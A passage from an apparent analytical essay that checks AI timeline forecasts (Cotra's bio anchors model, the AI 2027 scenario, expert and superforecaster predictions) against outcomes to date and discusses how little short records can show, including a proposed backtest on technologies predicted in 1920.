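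Structure also affected how confident the forecast was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used distributions that change over time. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. A version with a wide distribution for algorithmic progress might have had a similar median, but it would have given the actual rate a higher probability.

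*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea that one number was at fault. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, the extra computation a system uses while working on an answer. Cotra's model tracked the computation used in training. The reply cites an estimate that GPT-5's training took little more than twice as much computation as GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation had needed about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, the recent gains came partly from something the model left out. One commenter answered that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it changes the long-run trend much less than it changed the past two years.

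The biological comparisons are also disputed. Nematode worms account for most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, and according to the reply, this is a sign that the whole method had lost touch with reality. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. This defends the median, but it doesn't show that the central anchor is right.

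David Schneider-Joseph makes a more specific objection in a comment that Alexander reproduced in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at Cotra's slow rate, algorithms improve about 190-fold in twenty years. The same estimate can't be right for years that far apart, so there is little reason to trust it for 2020.

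On the evidence so far, the input explains most of the gap between Cotra's forecast and current ones. But this checks only growth rates, not an arrival date. Epoch AI's figures combine data from 2020 to 2025 with projections for later years, and 2030 has not come yet. The corrected model now matches other forecasts, but this is only agreement between models.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contained many dated predictions, so its writers could check it sooner. The AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Todd cites the project's later August 2026 assessment, which puts the figure at 70% to 90%.

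At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, an event due in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen in May 2029. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Some quantities were higher than the scenario predicted. For example, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario described the outcome its writers thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast, so a pace below 100% is roughly what they should have expected.

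The assumption of superexponential growth made the largest difference to the scenario's later dates, but it had almost no visible effect in the first year, so the grades for 2025 cannot settle the dispute over it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the doubling time stays constant, the time horizon becomes 3.4 times as long after eight months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it becomes 3.6 times as long, and measurement error could easily hide that difference. After 18 months, the time horizon is 16 times as long with constant doubling times and 29 times as long with shrinking ones, but an error in the first doubling time could still account for the gap.

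### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd scored several groups, and himself, on 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Some of the clearest results follow.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
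| 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were already higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd suggests that advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

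Forecasters were too cautious about some things, but Todd says most were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Revenue is the only quantity for which he thinks his own forecast may prove too high.

Todd attributes his errors partly to the structure of his forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or return to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, though low scores tend to multiply. A score that rises from 2% to 4% might next rise to 8%, 16% and 32%. A forecaster who saw the same first two scores but added two points each time would expect 10% instead of 32%, and the gap would come entirely from the choice of curve.

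He wrote that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. This is modest evidence that the choice of trend matters even over one or two years. But it comes from one forecaster judging his own record, over a period when the faster trend happened to continue.

### What so short a record can show

These checks cover few forecasts, and the forecasts' errors are related. Mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all depend on the general rate of AI progress, so five misses in the same direction are closer to one independent error than to five. The AI Futures Model also did not predict the speed-up reported in November 2026, which fits this pattern. If progress had stalled in 2025, the cautious forecasters would have looked accurate on almost every question.

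No model's forecast of AGI decades away has reached its forecast date. Until that date, a forecast can be checked only if the event happens sooner than expected. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have done so in September 2026, although validating the proof could take years. The same survey may contain forecasts that are decades too early, but those errors won't be visible for a long time. The errors that are visible will therefore tend to make long-run forecasters look too cautious.

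Even after a forecast's target date has passed, the outcome may reveal little about whether the forecast was right. Davidson's combined estimate gives AGI an 8% chance by 2036, and neither outcome can show that 8% was the right number. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that result was 92% likely on his forecast and 96% likely on a forecast of 4%, so it barely distinguishes between them. If AGI has arrived, the result favours the 8% forecast over the 4% forecast by two to one, but it favours a 50% forecast much more strongly.

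A forecaster could test such a probability only on many similar cases. Even a hundred independent forecasts would not be decisive. On average, eight of the hundred events would happen if the true chance were 8%, and four if it were 4%. Someone who concludes that the chance is 8% when six or more happen, and 4% otherwise, will be wrong about a fifth of the time.

### The backtest on predictions from 1920

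Davidson proposed testing his framework on technologies that people were predicting in 1920. A researcher could list those technologies, use the framework to estimate each one's probability of arriving by various dates, and compare the estimates with what happened. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test.

The list could provide evidence about both the model's inputs and its structure. Suppose it contains 100 technologies, work on each began in 1920, and they are as hard on average as the central calendar-year model assumes. The table shows how many should have arrived under three versions of the model, each set to give a technology a 25% chance of arriving in the first century of work.

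| Goals required for each technology | By 1945 | By 1970 | By 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 14 | 25 |
| Two | 4 | 11 | 25 |
| One hundred | fewer than 1 | 6 | 25 |

The number of arrivals by 2020 would test the first-trial probability, since the model predicts 50 with a probability of 1/100 and 9 with 1/1000. The dates of the arrivals would test the model's structure, because a model with many goals puts most arrivals late in the century. A forecast for AGI alone can't test the probability and the structure separately.

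Unlike Davidson's list of ambitious technologies, a list of technologies predicted in 1920 would have to include the failures. A researcher could find them by taking every prediction in sources from that year that met a fixed rule. The rule would be hard to write because people in 1920 often described technologies vaguely, and a researcher who knows which ones arrived could easily favour them. Many of the technologies would also share causes, such as cheap electricity or wartime spending, so 100 predictions would provide fewer than 100 independent tests.
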